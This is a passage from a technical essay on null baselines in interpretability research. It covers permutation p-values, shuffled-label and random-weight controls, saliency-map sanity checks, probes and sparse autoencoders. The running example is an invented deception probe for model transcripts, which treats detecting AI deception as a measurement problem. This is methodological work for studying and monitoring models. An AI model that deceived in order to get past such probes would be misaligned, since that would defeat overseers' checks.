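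The researcher should fix the test statistic before seeing any results and check that it behaves sensibly on null data. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the statistic was the difference in a feature's average activation between two groups. Dividing this difference by the feature's standard deviation is common, but here it made random labels look better than the real ones, because noise dominated the standard deviation under random labels. A statistic can also be too coarse to detect an effect. The interventions in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) hardly ever changed the text the models wrote. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the measured change was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. Comparing texts could hardly have separated a real effect from a placebo, and the paper rightly doesn't treat the zeros as evidence of no effect.

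Rerunning the whole analysis matters because each stage can fit noise. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction in activation space that is supposed to order 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled the labels, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels on every draw. A direction built to separate two groups will partly separate even random groups, and in the fixed-direction test only the real labels get this advantage.

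### Which null rules out what

The placebos of causal inference carry over to neural networks fairly directly:

| Causal inference | Interpretability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment | A random or unrelated direction | Steer the model along a random direction of the same length |
| Placebo outcome | A property the tool should not predict | Check whether a deception probe's score predicts the transcript's topic |
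| Placebo population | A random network, or one without the property | Fit the probe to a network with random weights, or to a model that never deceives |
| Random reassignment of treatment | Shuffled labels | Refit the probe after assigning "honest" and "deceptive" at random |

Coston's test for admissions algorithms uses race and gender as placebo outcomes. It first recalibrates the algorithm's scores for each outcome, so that the comparison doesn't depend on how common the outcomes are. The same approach would suit a deception probe, whose developer would have to show that the probe predicts deception better than it predicts topic.

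Each null model rules out a particular explanation and leaves others standing:

| Null model | Explanation that a pass counts against | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck, or a probe flexible enough to fit noise | Whether training produced the signal, and whether it concerns deception or something correlated with it |
| Fully reinitialized network | The architecture and the input text are enough | Which learned property the tool responds to |
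| One block reinitialized | That block makes no difference | Whether the block computes the property or only passes it on |
| Random rotation of the activations | Only distances and angles between activations matter | Whether the special directions mean what their labels suggest |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The effect was already there at that stage of training | Which part of later training produced it |
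| Random direction | Any push of that size would do the same | Whether other meaningful directions would work too |
| Fake concept | The method finds something for any concept defined this way | Whether a related real concept explains the result |

Shuffled labels are the easiest null to compute and to overrate. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly different networks represent the same words, and compared each score with scores computed after shuffling the word labels. It shuffled only among words of equal length, so that word length couldn't produce a false match. Every real score was higher than all of its shuffled scores, even when the comparison included an untrained network, so a network can beat shuffled labels without any training.

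Networks with random weights address this, and they often score surprisingly well. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small language models on either English stories or computer code, then measured how well their activations predicted brain activity in people reading sentences. On one dataset, the average correlation with the brain data was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for models with random weights. The code models' score is therefore weak evidence that learning to code produces something brain-like. Random-weight models can score this well because they still split text into tokens, keep track of word positions and mix information between words, and the researcher fits a readout on top. Parra therefore treats their score as a reference point for what training adds, not as a chance level.

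Reinitializing a single block gives a more local comparison, but it also corrupts the input to every later block. A probe on a later layer may therefore fail only because that input is corrupted.

Random rotation is a useless placebo for some tools, such as ordinary linear probes. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, so a probe refitted after the rotation would get practically the same score. Every null draw would tie with the real result, and the claim would fail the test however good the probe was. Rotation makes sense for claims about particular coordinates, such as the claim that individual neurons have meanings, because it mixes the neurons together.

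Partly trained checkpoints can show roughly when an effect appeared, but they are a poor basis for a p-value because a few snapshots from one training run aren't independent samples. It seems better to report a plot of the statistic against training time.

Tests with fake concepts and random directions can reveal a problem with a claim that has already passed the label shuffle. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a probe trained to locate a direction that researchers had inserted into a model's activations. The probe was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 86.1% for directions that represented real concepts and 80.2% for random ones. The probe could clearly detect an insertion, but very little of its success depended on the direction representing a real concept.

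These tests rarely need enough compute to justify skipping them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they require no retraining for methods applied after training, and several of the nulls take at most one model run per draw.

### Computing the p-value

Let B be the number of null draws. The paper's formula is:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

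*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) had already applied this formula to neural networks. Its 2019 Interpretability Randomization Test replaces selected features of an input with plausible random substitutes. It checks whether the model's output for the original input is unusually high compared with its outputs for the altered versions, then corrects for the number of features tested.

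The formula adds 1 to both b and B because the real result counts as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, nothing distinguishes the real result from the B null results, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, and its chance of ranking in the top k is k/(B + 1). If b null results are at least as large as the real one, the real one is in place b + 1, so the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Fisher's 70 pouring orders included the real one for the same reason.

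Leaving out the 1 gives b/B, which makes false positives too common. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, a result would pass if at most one null draw matched it. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. Using b/B also allows p-values of exactly zero, which are most harmful when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had an effect, and no correction can remove these, because zero times any number of tests is still zero.

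The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any B but has little power when B is small. At B = 20, a result is significant at the 5% level only if it beats every null draw. At B = 99, it can still be significant if up to four null draws match or beat it. The draws must be random. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns that using a selected subset of the possible shuffles can make a test far too lenient or far too strict, so a researcher shouldn't keep only the shuffles that look well mixed.

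Small B is a common problem when the null draws are whole networks. Parra had five English-trained models and three with random weights, and on two datasets every English-trained model beat every random one. There are 56 ways to choose three models out of eight, so the two-sided p-value is 2/56, or 0.036. That is the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give, but it wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The study's main analysis used a different test, and the advantage over random weights wasn't significant after correction there either (p = 0.145).

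Using several null families, such as shuffled labels and random weights, can increase the number of draws needed. Suppose there are K families and the researcher will claim success if the result beats any one of them. A Bonferroni correction then requires p ≤ 0.05/K for each family, so each one needs at least

B = K/0.05 − 1

draws. One family needs 19. Five families need 99 each, or 495 in total, and even then a family counts as beaten only if none of its draws matches the real result.

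If the claim requires the result to beat every family, no correction is necessary. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the researcher then has only one opportunity to reach the wrong conclusion. This rule is usually right for a safety claim because each family represents a different rival explanation. However, it reduces statistical power. If a real effect has an 80% chance of beating each of five families, and these chances are independent, it will beat all five only 33% of the time. A team that tests ten concepts and reports the ones that pass still has to correct for the ten.

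### An invented example with three verdicts

The numbers in this example are invented. A team writes 40 scenarios, 20 that lead a model to lie and 20 that don't, and collects five transcripts from each. It fits a deception probe at layer 16 on half of the scenarios and tests it on the other half, which contains 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts. The probe's AUROC is 0.72, meaning that a random deceptive transcript gets a higher score than a random honest one 72% of the time.

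The team first compares the observed AUROC with chance. If the probe were useless and the 100 transcripts were independent, the AUROC would average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.058. The observed value is 3.8 standard errors above 0.5, so p is about 0.0001.

Next, it refits the probe 999 times, shuffling the labels each time. Because all five transcripts from a scenario have the same label, it reassigns labels to whole scenarios, within each half. The null AUROCs also average about 0.5, but they vary much more than the formula predicts because transcripts from the same scenario resemble one another. Of the 999 null AUROCs, 33 are at least 0.72.

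Finally, the team uses the real labels again and fits the same kind of probe to 99 networks with random weights. The probes' average AUROC is 0.70, and 27 of them score at least 0.72.

| Comparison | Null results of at least 0.72 | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, by formula | None computed | 0.0001 | Overwhelming evidence |
| Shuffled labels | 33 of 999 | 34/1000 = 0.034 | Narrow pass |
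| Random weights | 27 of 99 | 28/100 = 0.28 | Fail |

The comparison with chance is wrong here because it assumes that the transcripts are independent. The other two p-values are both correct and don't conflict. The activations do differ between deceptive and honest scenarios, but an untrained network shows nearly the same difference. The most likely reason is that the scenarios are worded differently. Those meant to elicit lies might mention rewards or punishments more often, and an untrained network's activations preserve enough information about the words for a probe to detect this.

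So the team shouldn't claim that its probe reads a representation of deception that the model learned, or that no such representation exists. The trained network may contain one that adds little to what the probe can already learn from the wording in this dataset. Rewriting the scenarios so that the honest and deceptive ones use similar words would probably be a better use of time than running more null draws.

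Intervening on the model can also help show whether a probe has found something the model uses. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) fitted a probe to Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before the model wrote anything, which of two ways it would respond. The probe was 87% accurate in cross-validation, but that accuracy could come from differences between the prompts, so the interventions are better evidence. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of one of the two responses from 0% to 86%. Removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, whereas a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

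### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Suppose the team had tried all 32 layers of its model and chosen layer 16 because it had the highest AUROC on the test scenarios. The p-value of 0.034 would then be too small, because it compares the best of 32 real results with null results from a single layer. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one of 32 useless probes passing at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

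To correct for this, the team also selects the best layer in every null draw. For each of the 999 shuffles, it refits the probe at all 32 layers and records only the highest AUROC. It then compares 0.72 with these 999 maxima. If 119 of them reach 0.72, the corrected p-value is 120/1000, or 0.12, and the narrow pass becomes a fail. The team must also score each random-weight network by its best layer.

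Each shuffle must use the same reassigned labels at every layer to preserve the similarity between layers, which determines how much picking the best layer can improve the result. Brain researchers use the same method for voxels, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to record the maximum statistic across the image for each shuffle.

A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would also be valid, but it would need at least 639 draws and would treat 32 nearly identical layers as 32 separate chances of a false positive. Hemerik shows the difference by testing whether fuel economy is related to each of ten other variables in a dataset of five cars. The smallest individual p-value is 1/60, which Bonferroni raises to 1/6, so nothing is significant at the 10% level. Comparing with the maximum over the ten variables finds two significant relationships in the same data.

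Any other rule for reading results across layers should also be applied to the null draws. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed the 48 blocks of a model that predicts protein structures, to find the depth at which certain information first becomes readable. A natural rule is to choose the first of three consecutive layers that all exceed their null thresholds. In simulated data with realistic similarity between layers, this rule placed the start of a weak signal at stage 1 when it began at stage 20. On shuffled labels from the real model, where there was nothing to find, it gave a starting point 12% to 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Requiring five consecutive layers lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%.

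Choosing the layer without looking at the test data also avoids the problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers of a model using cross-validation on the training set, so the choice couldn't bias the scores on the evaluation sets. Parra avoided choosing a layer by averaging over all of them, as planned in advance. Averaging is safe, but it can dilute an effect that exists in only a few layers.

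Picking the best layer on the test data sometimes inflates accuracy only slightly. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), picking the best of twelve layers this way raised the average accuracy on each task by 0.001 to 0.019, compared with picking the layer on separate data. The inflation should be larger with more layers or less test data, and 20 test scenarios is a small test set.

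Trying several word positions, prompt templates or definitions of deception and keeping whichever scored best inflates a probe's score just as picking the best layer does. If researchers used a script to make the choice, they can rerun it on every null draw. But they can't repeat a choice they made by looking at plots for all 999 draws, so the only good solution is to test the final probe once on new data.

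## Randomizing the model's weights: saliency maps and probes

The hypothetical deception probe did better than probes trained on shuffled labels, but no better than probes trained on networks with random weights. Real methods have also failed the random-weights comparison, most famously saliency maps in 2018.

For saliency maps, the test statistic is usually the similarity between the maps from the trained and random networks, and a low similarity is the desired result. For probes, the test statistic is accuracy. The researcher has to refit the probe on every random network because the direction found in the trained network has no meaning in a random one.

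*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several versions of the test. Researchers can randomize all the weights, a single layer, or one layer after another from either end. With language models, they can also keep the original embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each word or word fragment at the input.

| Randomized | Kept as trained | What the comparison isolates |
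|---|---|---|
| All weights | Nothing | Everything the network learned |
| Layers from the output down | The early layers | Learned processing near the output |
| Layers from the input up | The late layers | Learned processing near the input |
| One layer | All other layers | The weights of that layer |
| Everything except the embeddings | The embeddings | What the layers add to the embeddings |

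The size, or norm, of the random weights matters too. Drawing new weights from a standard distribution usually changes the norm, while shuffling a layer's trained weights preserves it. If the new weights are much smaller, activations can shrink from layer to layer. This doesn't necessarily affect comparisons of how two saliency maps rank pixels. But many probes penalize large coefficients, and smaller activations require larger coefficients, so the random networks would score too low and the trained network would look better than it should by comparison. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe avoids this problem.

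### The original test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the main saliency methods of the time on image classifiers. The largest classifier was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. The others were small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on a similar set of clothing pictures.

The model-randomization test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random values in 17 steps, starting at the output, and computed new maps after each step. Randomizing single layers gave similar results. The data-randomization test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they were more than 95% accurate on the shuffled data. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Shuffling a probe's labels, by contrast, leaves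 the network unchanged. If a saliency map of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't have been explaining how the network relates scans to diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with four similarity measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure whether pixels have the same order of importance in two maps. One kept the signs of the pixel scores, so that evidence for a class counted differently from evidence against it, and the other ignored the signs. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, the team compared real maps with pure noise, and all four came out near zero.

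Most of the saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomizing weights | After shuffling training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient directly | Changed | Changed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their average gradients | Changed | Changed |
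| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Signs changed, but the digit was still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back | Barely changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted the digit |

Multiplying the gradient by the input gave much the same results as integrated gradients. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, was as insensitive to the weights as guided backpropagation.

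In one example, the team made two guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages, one using a trained network and one using a network with completely random weights. The two maps are almost indistinguishable. A doctor looking at the second might well think that the untrained network had examined the right bones.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. The output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps, and it often highlights the object that the classifier names, because objects have edges. People therefore can't tell by eye whether a map reflects the model or only the image.

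### Why some maps barely change

The similarity between integrated gradients maps before and after randomization was partly an artifact. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop integrated gradients, explained why in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The method gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that is the same in the real image and the blank one. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, like the blank image, so they score zero whatever the network's weights. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, these shared zeros push the rank correlation between the two maps close to 1.

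When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported both versions and shows the same pattern. The method depends on the weights, but people looking at an unsigned picture can easily miss this dependence.

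Guided backpropagation has a more serious problem. Take an input **x** and a network with one hidden layer, whose units have random weight vectors **w**ᵢ. A unit is active only if **w**ᵢ·**x** > 0, which means that its weight vector points to the same side as **x**. The gradient is the sum of rᵢ**w**ᵢ over the active units, where rᵢ is the signal coming back from the output. In a random network rᵢ is negative about half the time, so the sum is mostly noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals:

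R = Σ rᵢ**w**ᵢ, over units with **w**ᵢ·**x** > 0 and rᵢ > 0

Every vector left in this sum has a positive component along **x**, while the components perpendicular to **x** point in all directions and cancel out. With enough units, R is approximately proportional to **x**, so the "explanation" is a copy of the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves this for a family of methods that filter out negative signals in similar ways.

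The family includes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) had already found that LRP and several related methods fail the weight test. Many of them multiply a long chain of matrices with no negative entries, and such a chain converges to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix gives the same map, up to scale, for any input signal. The map therefore hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain, which is a flaw regardless of the weight test.

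A saliency map can also stay the same after randomization because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learned and which images the researcher uses for the test.

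Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image showed two objects from different groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. The random network's guided backpropagation map highlighted both objects, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, at least when part of the image is irrelevant to the label. However, they compared example maps by eye, which is a weakness because visual comparison was misleading in the original study. They also suspect that a carefully run randomization test is too easy to pass to help researchers choose between methods.

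### The dispute over rankings

Many researchers used the randomization test to rank methods, treating the one whose maps changed most as the best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this ranking disagreed sharply with the results of another standard test, occlusion, in which researchers blur the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on the occlusion test than the gradient, integrated gradients, or gradient times input, but worse on the randomization test.

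Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and SSIM is close to its minimum. A random number generator would therefore get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their good performance may come from the noise. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had shown that noise scores near zero. That makes high similarity meaningful, but it also means that low similarity can't distinguish a faithful map from a useless one.

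The order of randomization causes further trouble. Starting at the output leaves the early layers trained for most of the test, and Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map should then stay partly the same:

- If the early layers ignore a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can respond to it, so the patch should stay unimportant.
- Many networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the team randomized a late layer of ResNet-34, such a network, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed.
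- Strong activations tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. Suppose that a unit has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and every strong input is at least ten times as large as every weak one. By the paper's formula, the chance that the weak inputs together contribute more than a positive total from the strong ones is at most about 3%.

A method could score better under this test by adding noise to maps that were right to stay the same. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has an effect. (They don't treat occlusion as the truth either, since blurred images are unlike the training data and the choice of blur affects the result.)

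This seems right to me as a reading of the evidence, though "yes or no" still requires a threshold. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One repair averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other drops the comparison between maps, randomizes the whole network, and measures how much the entropy of the map rises:

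q = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The rankings changed a lot. On the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above a real method. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1. The repaired versions usually scored higher than the original, but no version averaged above 0.74.

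Whether a saliency map passes a randomization test still often depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.963 after full randomization, which suggests that the map fails the test. By other measures, the map had changed substantially: its ranking of image patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values can have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite disagreement for a variant of LRP. Randomizing the last three feed-forward layers of a network left the rank correlation at about 1.00 and the edge similarity at about 0.99, but SSIM was only around 0.5.

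*Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder's criticism. This removes one source of confusion but leaves others. Two of the methods in that paper produce a completely flat map on a fully random network, and the paper assigns such maps a similarity of zero by convention. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies a weather model, has a more informative design. It uses five random versions of the network and compares the trained and random maps with each other and with the input. If both maps resemble the input about as much as they resemble each other, the input probably explains the similarity.

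Someone running this test today should randomize the whole network several times, keep the signs, use at least two measures, and include the input and a noise map for comparison. Passing is still only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, notes that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative for its intended use.

### Three probes against 100 random networks

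Probes avoid the argument about similarity because their accuracy is a natural test statistic. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares each of three ordinary probing results with results from 100 random networks.

The first experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, and film reviews labeled positive or negative. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and fitted a linear probe for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from probes on the same layer of fully randomized copies of BERT. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so there may be a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

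A random network can do this well because it still gives each word its own vector, even if the vector is arbitrary. If **e**(word) is that vector and a sentence has n words, the average is roughly

**h** = (1/n) Σ **e**(word)

and the probe's score **w**·**h** is the average of **w**·**e**(word) over the sentence. By choosing **w**, the probe can give "awful" a low score and "wonderful" a high one. It has then learned to count emotional words, which is a decent way to classify film reviews. Random layers blur these word vectors but don't erase them, partly because BERT has skip connections too.

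Using 500 sentences, the researchers fitted a probe at each layer of BERT to label each word's part of speech. Probes on the trained model were most accurate in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only those layers did significantly better than random networks, and they beat random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common label. We'd expect this if the probe can label most words correctly from the word alone. "Table", for example, is usually a noun, so a network only needs to process the context for the exceptions.

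The third experiment repeated part of a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that language models represent space and time. The researchers gave Pythia-160m, a small language model, the names of places and fitted a probe to predict their latitude and longitude. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. For the null, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized all the later layers.

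A probe on the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. After the random layers, the R² was still about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations of the null scores above the random ones. This supports the claim that training gave the later layers some role in representing geography, but most of the information the probe recovers was already in the embeddings.

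In this last result, random layers damage the information in the embeddings, so a trained network that merely passed that information on intact would score 0.45 and easily beat the null of 0.38. To conclude that the later layers build a better map of the world, we should also require the trained network to beat its own embeddings. The figure of 25 standard deviations can also mislead, because random networks with the same embeddings differ little from one another, so a small improvement in R² can be many standard deviations. The improvement in R² is more useful to report.

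In all three cases, comparing the probe with random guessing made the network's contribution look much larger than it was. A random network passes on a great deal of its input, and a flexible enough tool will find structure in what comes through. (Researchers have reported readable SAE features and plausible circuits in random networks too.)

### What a failed test leaves open

A probe can fail the comparison with random networks even when the trained network's activations contain the information. The sentiment probe worked on BERT, so BERT's activations contain information about sentiment. The test only failed to find that training had made that information easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about the layers where the part-of-speech probe failed the same test.

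The test may also lack power. If random networks average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, a trained network needs about 83% to pass, so a real improvement of 2 points would fail. If random networks already score 98%, there is hardly any room to improve. Matching the wording of honest and deceptive examples helps here too. Using the same sentences in contexts where they are true and contexts where they are false would push random networks towards chance and leave room to detect a learned representation.

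Training can even make information harder for a linear probe to read. A network may discard details that don't help with its task, or store a property in a nonlinear form. If the property is stored nonlinearly, a linear probe on the trained network could score below probes on random networks, even though the trained network computes the property and relies on it.

A probe can also fail this test even when the network uses the information. For example, a trained model could judge film reviews entirely by words like "awful", whose identity a random network preserves just as well. Both networks would contain the information, but only the trained one would use it sensibly. The probe's accuracy can't reveal this difference because the probe is the researcher's own classifier and plays no part in the model's computation. Testing whether the trained model uses the information requires intervening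 on that model.

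## Comparing sparse autoencoders with random baselines

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, so researchers judge them by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how easy their features are to interpret. Researchers have shown that both measures can look good even when the SAE is trained on a random network, which has no learned features to find, or when part of the SAE itself is random.

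### How researchers train and score an SAE

From an activation **h**, an SAE computes a strength zⱼ for each of its m features, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

**z** = f(**Wh** + **c**)

**ĥ** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

The encoder, **W** and **c**, determines when each feature is active, and the function f sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder holds the directions **d**ⱼ and a constant **b**. In the standard design, training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

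‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets how heavily. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Neither objective measures whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that training an autoencoder to rebuild activations from a few features will lead it to the features that the network itself uses.

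Researchers commonly report four scores:

| Score | How it works | Part of the SAE it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 minus the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance | Encoder and decoder |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature from text that activates it, then a model predicts from the description which other text does | Encoder |
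| Sparse probing | Pick the feature whose activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, then classify examples using it alone | Encoder |
| Causal editing | Copy some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check that the model puts Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French | Encoder and decoder |

The causal editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every fact alone, including the intended one.

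Training an ordinary SAE on a randomized network tests whether a score depends on anything the network learned. Keeping the trained network but randomizing part of the SAE tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. An SAE that fails this second test may just have missed features that the network has.

### Random networks have readable features too

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained new SAEs on the ordinary models and on four altered versions:

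- all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control with trained weights, in which every word fragment (token) gets a fresh random vector each time it occurs

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. A judge then used each description to decide whether the tokens marked in passages of text were ones that activate the feature.

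For the largest model, the judge's AUROC was about the same for the trained network and the randomized ones at every layer tested. The judge wasn't just giving everything a high score, because the control, which had trained weights but inconsistent inputs, scored near chance. The control's features were unreadable, but random weights produced readable features when the inputs were consistent, so the score seems to depend much more on each word having a stable vector than on what the network learned to do with it.

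Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure that is already in text. Any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and concepts. Suppose the input is **x** = **Ds**, where **s** is a mostly zero vector that records which concepts are present. Multiplying by a random matrix **R** gives **Rx** = (**RD**)**s**, which changes the directions but keeps the same **s**, so an SAE may be able to recover **s** from either **x** or **Rx**. Random networks might also create sparsity. In toy experiments, a few features could reconstruct a small random network's outputs almost as well when its inputs were pure noise as when they were sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

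Two earlier results did show a difference between trained and random networks. In one-layer language models, automated scores distinguished the two. Similarly, Heap and colleagues found that random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, the small end of their range, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. Another likely reason for the chess result is that a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network has to combine its inputs to represent one, not merely preserve them.

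This also suggests where to look for a difference in language models. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features score well because they are easy to describe.

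High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control's unreadable features had high entropy at every layer. A better sign would be that a feature responds to many different words and still has a description that predicts when it is active. The distinction between abstract and single-word features matters for safety claims because a random network can easily have a feature for the word "lie", even though it can't have learned one for deception.

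### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs, each set to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

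When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. The bias towards common features is a problem for researchers looking for deception, which is presumably rare in the web text they use to train SAEs.

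The artificial problem may be harder than the real one because it has fewer dimensions per active feature. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or five dimensions for each, while the SAEs the team trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, or about 14 for each. On the other hand, the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real features.

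Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, then compared them with three partly random variants. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

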